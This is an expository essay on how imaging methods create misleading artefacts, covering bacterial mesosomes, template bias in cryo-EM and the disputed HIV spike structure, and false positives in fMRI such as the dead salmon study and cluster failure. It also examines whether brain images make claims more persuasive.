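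The counts from *Streptococcus faecalis* strengthen Rasmussen's argument. Chemically different methods may still share errors, because different treatments can disturb a membrane in similar ways. Osmium tetroxide and glutaraldehyde act on different parts of the cell, yet mesosomes appeared with both, and also with glycerol when neither fixative was used. The glutaraldehyde result supported mesosomes by the same reasoning that had used methylene blue to confirm dendritic spines.

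Sylvia Culp replied that Rasmussen had not read enough of the research. In *Defending Robustness*, she argues that the more robust body of data eventually opposed mesosomes, and that microscopists rightly rejected them for this reason. Her account explains why fewer studies could outweigh 15 years of agreement. Suppose a real structure would show up under every method, and an artefact would show up under any one method with a probability of 20%. If three methods have independent faults, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 125. If all three share the same fault, the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. A reader who began at even odds should be about 99% confident that the structure is real in the first case and 83% in the second.

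It is hard to know which case applies. In the early 1960s, a microbiologist could see that laboratories used different bacteria, plastics and stains, but could not know that the folds depended on fixation. Culp's standard is therefore easier to apply after someone has traced the error than before. Researchers can still use it by looking for a step that all the agreeing methods share and trying to do without it.

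Hudson (1999) argues in *Mesosomes* that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", accepting what a procedure showed when they had reason to trust it, and that counting independent methods played little part. This explains why a few studies of frozen cells were so influential. It also suggests a way out of the regress, because researchers can test a procedure without already knowing whether mesosomes exist. In one such test, frozen yeast grew again after thawing, but yeast is not a bacterium, and a cell might survive small changes to its membranes.

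Nanninga helped with another test, this one of whether a crack runs along the surface of a membrane or splits it down the middle, which microscopists disagreed about. He made replicas of both halves of the same broken bacteria, enlarged each set to about 10 square metres of prints, and walked over them on the library floor until he found a matching pair. The results supported the view that the membrane splits. Such work gives reasons to trust a method, but it often compares one view of a specimen with another, so reliability and independent checks are hard to separate completely.

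Hudson later extended his criticism to robustness in general, and argued that independence is unclear as a concept. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Seeing Things*, a review of his book, defends a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one report does not change the probability of the other. Hudson objected that a single witness would then count as independent of himself. The reviewer answers that this is false, because once we learn that a witness made a report, the probability that he made it rises to 1. Sober's definition also fits the mesosome case. Images of two osmium-fixed specimens are not independent, because even someone who knew that mesosomes were unreal would expect them in the second specimen after seeing them in the first.

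The reviewer also objects to Hudson's advice to rely on the best method and ignore the rest, because methods are rarely either perfect or worthless, and several weaker ones can together outweigh a stronger one. The review concludes that robustness is useful but fallible. That seems right, but the review leaves out why Nanninga's experiment was effective. A controlled comparison that linked mesosomes to a particular preparation step was enough to cast doubt on them, without many methods or one perfect method. Frozen sections were then needed to answer the objection that unfixed mesosomes were hard to see.

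In 2001, Rasmussen criticised philosophers who base general claims about science on its history, arguing that the methods in the mesosome episode had not stayed constant enough to support such claims. Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003). Nanninga, whose experiments had become a standard example, remarked that epistemologists "disagree about thinking about science".

### Folds in damaged bacteria

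Microscopists still see similar folds, especially in bacteria treated with substances that harm them. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* compares *Bacillus subtilis* grown for 12 hours with and without diaphorin, a natural compound that inhibits its growth. Mesosome-like structures were frequent in the treated bacteria and filled some of the cells, but were inconspicuous in the untreated ones. The researchers accepted that chemical fixation produces mesosomes, but took the difference as a sign that diaphorin had altered the membranes.

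Studies of *Staphylococcus aureus* report similar effects. In *Changes in the Ultrastructure of Staphylococcus aureus Treated with Cationic Peptides*, all cells treated with either of two antimicrobial peptides had mesosomes, whereas the disinfectant chlorhexidine produced large layered structures of a different kind. *Potential antivirulence and antibiofilm activities of sub-MIC of oxacillin* reports some mesosome-like structures after treatment with one-eighth of the amount of the antibiotic oxacillin needed to stop growth.

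An artefact can therefore carry information about the specimen. If treated and untreated bacteria go through the same preparation, a consistent difference between them probably comes from the treatment. The drug might fold the membrane while the cell is alive, or weaken it so that it folds later in the fixative. Freezing treated bacteria without fixation would help to separate these explanations. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* reports this kind of comparison for stacked membranes in other cells, where convoluted shapes appeared repeatedly after chemical fixation but never after high-pressure freezing.

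Higgins and Daneo-Moore had used a similar observation to draw a stronger conclusion, that mesosomes must be real. When they blocked protein production with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, the average area of mesosome membrane in a slice rose by about 85%. They reasoned that mesosome size was responding to changes in the living cell. But the size of an artefact can also depend on the state of the cell, as the later antibiotic studies suggest.

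A few researchers still treat mesosomes as working parts of bacteria. Li, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, call them "unique membranous structures" involved in several fundamental processes. But peroxide can damage cells and might make their membranes more likely to fold during fixation, so an association with it would not establish that mesosomes have these roles.

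## The HIV spike protein and images averaged from noise

In 2012 and 2013, Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and colleagues in Boston published two structures of the protein that HIV uses to enter human cells. They computed both from large collections of electron-microscope images, each too noisy to show the protein clearly. Critics replied that the images might contain no protein, and that the structure might have come from the template used to search for the protein. A computer can produce this kind of artefact from random numbers, without any specimen, whereas chemicals created mesosomes inside real bacteria.

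### How averaging produces a structure

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), a microscopist freezes a thin film of protein solution so quickly that the water sets like glass. This avoids fixatives and stains, but the electron beam damages the protein, so the exposure has to be weak. TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis* gives a typical dose of 40 to 70 electrons per square ångström (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). At that dose, one picture of a molecule is mostly noise. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach*, a 2019 study by Wang, Yu and colleagues from Mao's group, gives the usual signal-to-noise ratio as 0.005 to 0.05. At the lower figure, the noise has 200 times the power of the signal.

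Researchers therefore combine many pictures, in four steps:

- Picking: a person or program searches each large picture, called a micrograph, and cuts out small patches that seem to contain one molecule, or particle. Many programs do this by comparing every position with a template.
- Alignment: a program shifts and rotates the patches to match a reference image or each other, and groups those that seem to show the molecule from the same direction.
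- Averaging: the program averages each group. The molecule is in every patch but the noise differs, so the noise partly cancels.
- Reconstruction: the program combines averages from many directions into a three-dimensional map. It often uses views of that map as references for another round of alignment.

If *N* patches are perfectly aligned, averaging them multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by *N*. A thousand patches with a ratio of 0.005 would give an average with a ratio of 5, which is easy to see. But this assumes that the molecule is present and the alignment is correct. If the patches contain only noise, aligning them to a template or reference can produce an average that resembles it.

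### Einstein from noise

The standard demonstration uses a portrait of Albert Einstein as the reference. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints a 2009 version by Shatsky and colleagues. They generated 1,000 images of pure noise, aligned each one to the portrait and averaged them, which produced a recognisable image of Einstein.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026) write the procedure as an algorithm in *Einstein from Noise*, a mathematical analysis first released in 2024. Let *x* be the portrait, *n*ᵢ the *i*th noise image, *M* the number of noise images, and T(*s*) the operation that shifts an image by *s* pixels, moving pixels that leave one edge to the opposite edge. The angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding the products, which gives a high number when the images match.

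1. For each noise image, find the shift *s*ᵢ that makes ⟨*n*ᵢ, T(*s*)*x*⟩ as large as possible.
2. Undo that shift, so that the part of the noise that best matches the portrait lies where the portrait would be.
3. Average the results: *x̂* = (1/*M*) Σ T(−*s*ᵢ)*n*ᵢ.

Without the first two steps, the average would approach zero. Each noise pixel is as likely to be above zero as below it, so the average of *M* independent values shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*. Shifting the images by random amounts would not change this, but alignment does, because the program chooses each shift based on the same noise that it then averages.

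A two-pixel image is enough to show the effect. Suppose the portrait has a bright left pixel and a dark right one, and every noise pixel comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The only possible shift swaps the two pixels. To match the portrait, the program swaps them whenever the right one is brighter. After alignment, the left pixel is always the larger of two random numbers, which averages about +0.56, and the right pixel averages about −0.56. The average image has the portrait's pattern even though the noise images were generated without it.

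With larger images, the program takes the best of thousands of matches instead of the better of two. The match between the final average and the portrait is

⟨*x̂*, *x*⟩ = (1/*M*) Σ max ⟨*n*ᵢ, T(*s*)*x*⟩

Each match score has a mean of zero, but the maximum of several such scores has a positive mean. As the number of averaged images, *M*, grows, the leftover noise shrinks but this positive mean does not, so more data makes the false portrait clearer.

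### What the template fixes in the average

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Balanov and colleagues prove that, in white Gaussian noise, the phases of the average converge to those of the portrait as the number of images, *M*, grows, with a mean squared error that falls as 1/*M*. The magnitudes need not converge to the portrait's. Phases largely determine where edges and contours lie, so the face is recognisable even though its contrast is wrong.

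For very large images, the average converges to a scaled copy of the portrait, and the strongest waves converge first. The average stays positively correlated with the template whatever the statistics of the noise, although the phases may no longer converge.

Cryo-EM requires working out how each molecule was turned in three dimensions, which is harder than shifting a flat picture. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) comes closer to this problem. It studies sets of points that a program rotates to match a template, including cases where one dimension is lost, as in a photograph. Yin and Ling prove that the expected average of pure noise keeps the template's principal directions and changes only how far it stretches along each of them. More observations reduce the random variation around this average but do not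 remove the bias.

If the data contain a faint real signal of strength *η*, that signal changes the expected average only by an amount of order *η*², under a condition on the template that ordinary three-dimensional shapes meet. Halving a weak signal therefore cuts its influence to about a quarter, and the template dominates. This matters because critics of a real structure seldom know that the data are pure noise. But the model behind this result leaves out much of the cryo-EM process, including particle picking, and assumes that the match between points in the data and points in the template is already known.

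### Selecting patches that resemble a template

Picking can also create a picture from noise. In Einstein from noise, the program keeps every image and moves it, whereas a template-based picker searches a huge number of positions and keeps the few that happen to look like the template. This selection can produce the picture without any later alignment.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for one template. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the squares of the template's pixel values add up to 1. A patch's match score then follows the same bell curve. About 1 patch in 14,000 scores above 3.8, and the average score among those patches is about 4.0. If only those patches are selected, their average contains the template multiplied by about 4.0. In a patch of 48 × 48 pixels, the noise has a total size of about 48, compared with 4.0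 for the template, so nobody could see the template in a single patch. Averaging 1,000 selected patches reduces the noise to 48 ÷ √1,000, or about 1.5, and the template stands out.

Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, ran this experiment with standard cryo-EM software. They searched 1,000 micrographs of pure noise using 20 views of a known molecule, with a threshold of 3.8, and kept 200,000 patches. They then sorted the patches with a program that started without a reference. The averages closely resembled the views used for picking, whether the molecule was a ribosome from a malaria parasite or the enzyme β-galactosidase. In a three-dimensional version, 20,000 selected blocks of noise produced a volume that had a correlation of 0.9 with the template.

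Removing the explicit template does not fully solve the problem. Topaz, a widely used neural network that learns to pick particles from labelled examples, also produced repeatable structure from pure noise. Interpretability researchers make a similar selection when they display only the inputs that activate a feature most.

### The hollow trimer

HIV has about 10 to 14 spikes on its surface, and they are the only targets that antibodies can use to block infection. Vaccine designers therefore want to know the spike's exact shape. Each spike is a trimer, made of three copies of the same unit. Each unit has an outer part, gp120, and a part, gp41, that anchors it in the virus's membrane. The two parts start as one long protein, which an enzyme in the host cell later cuts.

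In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Mao, Wang and colleagues altered the protein so that it stayed uncut, extracted it from cell membranes with detergent and froze it. They calculated a map from 90,306 particle images, with a stated resolution of 10.8 Å. The map showed a cage-like trimer with an empty space along its central axis, an unusual shape that they suggested helps HIV evade antibodies. Their 2013 PNAS paper reported a more detailed structure of the uncut trimer at about 6 Å, fine enough to make out some of the coils in a protein chain.

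The 2012 paper offered several checks, none of which could rule out template bias. Antibodies that recognise correctly folded spikes bound to the purified protein. This was good evidence that the sample contained the right protein, but not that the selected image patches showed it. The map also agreed with an earlier, blurrier map of spikes on whole viruses. That agreement would be weaker evidence if earlier maps had influenced which particles were picked, and the methods section does not explain how the researchers picked them. Wang and colleagues later cited this structure among those made by template matching followed by maximum likelihood.

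Mao and colleagues also fitted known structures of gp120's inner and outer halves into the map. Each half fitted well, but not in the arrangement seen in crystals of gp120 bound to the human receptor. They took this as a sign that the protein changes shape when it binds, which was plausible, but two pieces are easier to fit into a wrong map when they are moved separately. The strong density where the three copies of gp120 met also convinced them that this region had a stable structure, because disordered parts should fade when averaged. But a pattern supplied by a template would not fade either. Because the software imposed threefold symmetry, the map would have been symmetrical whatever was in the images.

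### The objections and the reply

Richard Henderson, Marin van Heel and Sriram Subramaniam published separate responses in PNAS in 2013. The main question was whether the Boston group's images contained any particles. According to Yin and Ling, Henderson explained how picking with a template can produce convincing maps from noise, and van Heel demonstrated this on micrographs of random noise. Subramaniam (2013), in *Structure of trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins*, also disputed the work. His group published a rival structure that autumn, so he had both expertise and a stake in the outcome. Lecture slides from the New York Structural Biology Center (NYSBC, 2016) later used the HIV trimer to warn students that picking with templates from very noisy images "is dangerous".

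*Reply to Subramaniam, van Heel, and Henderson* (2013) defended the work. In a separate paper, *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*, Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013) gave the technical case for their approach. They proposed picking particles with one mathematical rule, template matching, and verifying them with another, maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood considers every possible alignment of a patch and weights each by its probability, instead of committing to the best one. They argued that noise which happens to satisfy the first rule should not also satisfy the second.

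They tested this on noise, using a view of their own HIV trimer as the template. They selected 4,485 patches from 200 simulated micrographs. The plain average of these patches closely resembled the trimer, which they attributed to template bias. They then aligned the patches by maximum likelihood from three starting points: one noise patch, a featureless blurred disc, and the trimer-like average. After more than 3,000 rounds, the first two had produced no trimer, and the trimer in the third had faded away. They got the same result with 4,591 patches from real micrographs of protein-free frozen buffer.

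They also simulated micrographs of a different protein, influenza haemagglutinin, and picked particles with the HIV template. At signal-to-noise ratios of 0.002 and above, the final averages clearly showed haemagglutinin. At 0.0005, more than half were blank, and none showed the HIV trimer.

These tests are good evidence that maximum likelihood can overcome a misleading template when a real signal is present. The noise tests are weaker support for the disputed structures. They stopped at two-dimensional averages, before the step that builds a three-dimensional map. They also used only about 4,500 patches, whereas the 2012 map used 90,306, and a faint pattern that disappears in the smaller set might remain in the larger one. A randomised baseline works best when it uses as much noise as there was real data and puts it through all the same steps.

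Balanov and colleagues later showed in experiments that the second rule does not always provide protection. They proved that, when a template is used to select patches of pure noise, maximum-likelihood estimates of the group averages converge to versions of the templates. Selection leaves patches that really do share a faint pattern, so a second method that looks for common patterns can find it without making any error of its own. The result depends on the settings, which may be why the Boston group saw the template fade.

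The Boston group therefore conceded that template picking can produce an average that looks like the template, but not that this had happened in its published structures. Six years later, Wang and colleagues again defended the two-rule approach, with a view of the 2012 trimer as a template. But they found that the approach began to lose reliability at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.005, which they described as the bottom of the range for ordinary cryo-EM images. The 2013 study had reported success at 0.002 and put the limit as low as 0.001. The revised limit leaves much less room for using the method on very faint particles.

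### The structures of October 2013

Three papers from other groups appeared in late October 2013. *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* (Grant, 2013) reported that the three agreed closely with one another and contradicted the central cavity, and that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. The abstract of one of the three, from Subramaniam's group at the US National Cancer Institute, is reproduced by Proteopedia and describes a structure at about 6 Å with three gp41 helices at the trimer's core, roughly where the Boston map had a void.

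The other two papers came from the Scripps Research Institute and Weill Cornell Medical College. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, one used cryo-EM and the other used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers work out a structure from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The agreement is more informative because a mistake in picking faint particles out of micrographs could not have affected the crystallography paper, although crystallography has its own forms of model bias.

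The disagreement could still have had an innocent explanation, because the groups had not studied identical proteins. The Scripps and Weill Cornell groups used a cut, soluble trimer that they had modified to hold together, and the National Cancer Institute's trimer had antibodies attached. Mao's was uncut, came from a membrane and had nothing bound to it. Physics Today's *Structure of important HIV protein disputed* (2013) left open whether the disagreement came from the imaging, the engineering of the molecules or something else.

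Later work made it unlikely that the hollow appeared because the trimer was uncut. *Conformational States of a Soluble, Uncleaved HIV-1 Envelope Trimer* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2017) found that an uncut trimer can be compact and close to the natural form. *Structure of a cleavage-independent HIV Env recapitulates the glycoprotein architecture* (Sarkar, Bale and colleagues, 2018) found that a trimer that does not need cutting also has a shape matching the natural, cut one. Both studies used engineered, soluble proteins, so they do not exactly repeat the 2012 experiment. But several different preparations now lack the hollow, which makes it very unlikely to be a feature of the natural spike. This does not prove that the Boston images were pure noise, since poor alignment of real particles can also produce a wrong map.

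### Checks on an averaged image

Cryo-EM researchers measure resolution by splitting the images into two halves, calculating a map from each, and comparing the maps at increasingly fine levels of detail. The stated resolution is the level at which the correlation between the maps falls below a chosen cut-off. The 2012 trimer paper used a cut-off of 0.5, and the National Cancer Institute used 0.143 for its structure.

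The comparison can mislead if both halves have been aligned to the same reference, because the reference puts the same false detail into both. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) describes two accepted ways to prevent this. One is to process the halves independently throughout refinement. The other is to use only coarse detail when working out the particles' orientations, so that agreement in finer detail cannot come from the alignment.

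Refining two halves of the data independently protects against mistaking fitted noise for signal, but not against an error made before the split. If one template picked all the particles, each half contains the same faint pattern, and both refinements can recover it. Agreement between the halves then shows that the result is repeatable, not that the pattern is real, just as the schoolboys at Greenwich could agree on a canal that was not there.

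Chen and colleagues added a test that measures how much noise a procedure has fitted. They replaced all detail in the images finer than a certain level with noise, then ran the same processing again. Any correlation beyond that level must come from the procedure, because the images no longer contain real information there. In lecture slides from 2012, Henderson explained that where the original data give a higher correlation than the altered data, the difference is real information, and everything else is "overfitted noise". The baseline therefore comes from the same particles and software as the result being tested.

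Another check, which Rosenthal and Henderson described in *Optimal Determination of Particle Orientation, Absolute Hand, and Contrast Loss*, is to take two micrographs of the same particles, tilting the specimen holder by a known angle in between. A program works out each particle's orientation from the first micrograph. If the orientation and the map are right, turning the map by the known angle should predict how that particle looks in the second.

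This test is hard for a map made from noise to pass, because the second exposure has new noise. A patch that resembled the template by chance in the first picture is no more likely than any other patch to resemble the tilted template in the second. Henderson, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Tilt-Pair Analysis of Images from a Range of Different Specimens*, applied the method to many kinds of particle. They regarded a result as convincing if about 60% of particles formed a single cluster around the expected tilt. The test can confirm a map only down to a certain level of detail, but the question about the HIV trimer concerned its overall shape.

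All these checks require the original images. The 2012 paper gave a database number for its finished map, so other researchers can examine the map but can't use it to check whether the particles were real. Since then, cryo-EM researchers have increasingly deposited their micrographs and particle images in EMPIAR, a public archive.

### Egelman's reanalysis of the MAVS filament

A dispute in 2014 showed that disagreements are much easier to settle when the images are available. Part of MAVS, a protein that helps human cells respond to viruses, assembles into long filaments. Xu and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure of this filament in the journal eLife at a resolution of about 9.6 Å. They described a three-stranded helix with threefold symmetry and posted images of the filaments online.

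Helical filaments are easy to average because a single picture shows the same protein from many angles. But the researcher has to specify how far each copy is rotated and raised relative to the last, and different arrangements can produce similar images. The program then imposes the chosen symmetry on the map, much as a program for feature visualisation builds in assumptions about what an image should look like. At moderate resolution, the wrong symmetry can still give a smooth and plausible filament. Comparing maps made from separate halves of the data does not expose the mistake if both maps were built with the same symmetry.

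Edward Egelman, a specialist in helical structures, downloaded the posted images and reanalysed them. In *Ambiguities in Helical Reconstruction* (2014), he concluded that Xu and colleagues had almost certainly imposed the wrong symmetry. He added that comparing their atomic model with their own map should have warned them. Here the images did contain the protein, and the error came from an assumption about how its copies were arranged.

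Egelman had a stake in the dispute because he had co-authored a competing structure, a single-stranded helix at about 3.6 Å. That structure was strong evidence because a map at this resolution starts to show the side chains of individual amino acids. Researchers know the shapes of these side chains in advance, and a map with the wrong symmetry is unlikely to reproduce them. Readers could also check Egelman's reanalysis by repeating it with the same images. Xu and colleagues published a correction in 2015.

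## Brain scans, the dead salmon and whether pictures persuade

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) produces pictures of a grey brain with a few coloured patches. Each patch marks a place where a statistical test gave a result above a chosen cut-off, and the rest looks grey because the software hides lower results. Like a protein map averaged from noisy micrographs, the picture comes from a long calculation. Researchers have measured how often this calculation goes wrong by running it on scans that contained no real effect. Psychologists have also used brain scans to test whether a picture can convince people of more than its content justifies.

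### From blood flow to coloured patches

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nearby nerve activity by a few seconds, not the firing of nerve cells itself. Software divides the scanned volume into small boxes called voxels. A whole brain has roughly 50,000 voxels when each is 3 millimetres wide, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

In a simple experiment, a volunteer alternates between a task and rest. Researchers line up the scans to cancel small head movements and usually blur them slightly to reduce noise. A program then compares each voxel's recorded signal separately with the signal expected if blood flow rose during the task. This gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the task had no effect on that voxel. The program colours the voxels whose p-value is below a threshold, often 0.001, and lays the colours over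 a sharper scan of the anatomy.

A threshold of 0.001 is strict for one test but not for 50,000. If the task had no effect anywhere, about 50 voxels (50,000 × 0.001) would still pass by chance. A picture with some coloured spots is therefore likely whether or not the brain responds to the task, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Researchers can correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here lowers the threshold to one in a million. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the image, the familywise error rate, below 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so it misses some real effects. Another method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported.

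### A dead salmon in the scanner

In a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues showed what can happen without a correction. They put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and, during a scan of less than six minutes, showed it photographs of people in social situations, with 12 seconds of rest between presentations. They asked the fish what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling.

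The researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of 0.001 and ignoring groups of fewer than three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. Chance alone would produce about eight on average before small groups were excluded, and blurring makes false positives clump together. Bennett and colleagues' full paper, which has the same title, describes one cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When the researchers controlled either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate, no voxels remained, even after they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

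Correction was common at the time but far from universal. Bennett and colleagues found it in 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* and in 60 to 75% of those in four other journals. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had used it. Many of the others relied instead on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size. The paper cites a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels produced clusters in random noise almost every time.

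In *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, Murphy reported that some researchers thought correction would hide true effects, and that Bennett suggested publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. In a talk listed in Vanderbilt University's *Department of Biostatistics Seminar/Workshop Series* (2013), the speaker objected that an equally strong result in a dead minnow would have survived the correction, because a smaller fish has fewer voxels to test.

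In a fish with 50 voxels, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001, so a voxel with a p-value just below 0.001 would count as significant. At that threshold, such a fish would produce a false positive in only about one scan in 20, whereas the salmon's 8,064 tests should produce several in a typical scan. The more voxels researchers search, the less surprising a coloured spot is, just as the best unit is less surprising when a researcher has examined more units.

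Practice has improved since then. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* covered 388 studies and found that a much smaller share reported uncorrected results than the 6% to 41% found in earlier surveys.

### False clusters in standard software

The same survey found that about 70% of studies tested clusters of voxels rather than single voxels. In this approach, a program first selects voxels with a fairly lenient threshold, then tests whether any group of adjacent ones is larger than chance would produce. This requires knowing how large clusters usually are in pure noise.

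In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the three main software packages for analyzing brain scans on real scans of resting volunteers. They pretended that the volunteers had been doing a task, formed random groups and ran 3 million group analyses, so they could treat any effect as false. The packages should have reported at least one false positive in 5% of the analyses. The packages met this standard for single voxels but not for clusters, mainly because the standard methods assumed that the similarity between voxels fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the similarity extends further, so noise forms larger clusters than the methods predicted.

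Reimers (2016), in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*, quotes the paper's two most widely repeated figures: false-positive rates of "up to 70%" and doubts about some 40,000 studies. The first figure means that up to 70% of analyses with certain settings had at least one false cluster, not that 70% of published findings were false. Yet headlines collected by Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, described a software bug that could invalidate 15 years of research.

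The second figure was too high. Eklund and colleagues changed the sentence in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) to question "a number of fMRI studies" and added that the effect would be greatest for weakly significant results. Nichols told Scientific American in *After Another Statistical Speed Bump, Is the Science of fMRI Learning from Its Mistakes?* that the number was closer to 3,500. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting, a first threshold of 0.01.

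Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping using random field theory*, replied that the method fails only when the first threshold is lenient, and that this was already well known. Specialists may have known it, but many researchers still used lenient thresholds. The claim that the method fails only at lenient thresholds is too strong, because when Eklund and colleagues tried new pretend tasks in 2018, all three packages performed poorly on scans from Beijing even at a threshold of 0.001.

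The 2018 study also found a problem with the baseline. Some pretend tasks happened to match signals from a large vein at the top of the head, which lies in the same place in everyone. This produced false clusters even with a permutation test, which estimates chance from the scans themselves without assuming a bell-shaped curve. The problem was worst in scans from Oulu in Finland, and went away only after the researchers trained a program on those scans to remove such signals. A baseline with "nothing to find" can still contain structure unrelated to the claim, so researchers have to examine the baseline too.

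### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even valid statistics leave researchers with many choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about activity in a named brain region, and had up to 100 days to answer yes or no. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

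For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five, 21 to 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible 50%. The pictures differed even more. The median overlap between two teams' coloured areas was at most 6% of the voxels that either had coloured, and for every hypothesis the number of coloured voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands across teams.

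Teams agreed more before they applied a threshold. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had full maps that correlated strongly with one another, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85. Two teams with nearly the same map could therefore print very different pictures if a patch lay just above the threshold in one map and just below it in the other.

A reviewer who saw only the final picture would not have noticed this. Researchers in the field didn't anticipate it either. When they bet on the results in a prediction market, they overestimated how many teams would report significant findings, even those who had analysed the data themselves.

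### Showing results below the threshold

In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop hiding results that miss the threshold. Their proposal builds on a 2012 paper by Allen and colleagues. Voxels above the threshold would appear in full colour with an outline, and the rest would appear fainter as their results get weaker.

In one example, a conventional image has a single patch on the right side of the brain, which suggests that only that side responded. The faded version also shows a weaker response in the matching place on the left. The researchers then present three other possible results that would produce the same conventional image: a left side that responds in the opposite direction, a left side that does not respond, and blotches of noise throughout the brain. The conventional image therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between any two of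 these results.

Thresholded images can also change for trivial reasons. Taylor and colleagues removed volunteers one at a time from a group of 47. One removal reduced the number of clusters by 25%, another increased it by 18%, and one cluster disappeared and then came back. The faded maps hardly changed.

They also argue that thresholding caused most of the apparent disagreement among the 70 teams, whose maps usually had similar patterns but differed in strength. The 2020 study partly supports this. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold to every team's map, the disagreement remained about as large. This would happen if the maps differed in strength, because the same threshold would keep a result in stronger maps and remove it from weaker ones. But some of the disagreement was already present before thresholding. The average correlation between all pairs of full maps was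 only 0.18 to 0.52. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps with the opposite pattern to the majority, four of them because their model did not properly separate two effects.

Taylor and colleagues use the salmon as another example. Bennett and colleagues were making the narrow point that researchers should correct for multiple tests, but readers often cite their paper as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues blame this misreading on the paper's only figure, which shows the coloured voxels before correction. The blank result after correction appears only in the text. Taylor's team scanned another dead salmon and printed the results before and after correction, with faded colours and the area outside the fish, where the same blotchy pattern continues. Readers can then see that any patch inside the fish is probably noise.

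Some researchers objected that faded colours would bring back false positives. Taylor and colleagues answer that the outlines still mark the strict result, and that it is arbitrary to erase a cluster because its error rate is 5.01% rather than 5%. This is a good argument for printing the weaker results, but it's less clear how people will read them. Faint, scattered colours might lead readers to see patterns in noise, as the Greenwich schoolboys saw lines in scattered marks. Testing this would require asking readers to interpret both kinds of image when the right answer is known.

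### Experiments on the persuasive power of brain images

An uncorrected scan can mislead a careful reader, but so can a table of the same results. To find out whether a picture makes a claim more persuasive, researchers have to present the same claim with and without the picture.

In 2008, the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel reported three such experiments. People read short articles about brain research and rated the scientific reasoning in them. Articles with a brain image were rated higher than those with a bar graph, a more abstract map of brain activity or no picture. McCabe and Castel suggested that brain images influence people because they give abstract mental processes a physical basis.

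The finding became well known, but others had trouble repeating it. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on it and failed, so they ran 10 replications with nearly 2,000 people, using materials similar to those of McCabe and Castel's third experiment. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013) combines their results with the original data. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a later study of what makes people believe online posts, summarises the outcome as "little to no evidence" for a persuasive effect.

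A small experiment can easily miss a modest effect or exaggerate it. If 2,000 people are divided equally between two versions of an article, the margin of error on the difference between their average ratings is about 0.09 standard deviations. With 100 people, it is about 0.39. The replications therefore don't rule out a slight effect, but they make a large one unlikely for this kind of article.

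The evidence is against the idea that people had become used to neuroscience by 2013. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* describes an earlier study in which Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant sentences about the brain. The sentences made the bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on the good ones. Michael and colleagues did replicate this effect of wording, according to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013). The Digest adds that the article in the image experiments, a news story about lie detection, already contained neuroscience language, which may have left little for a picture to add.

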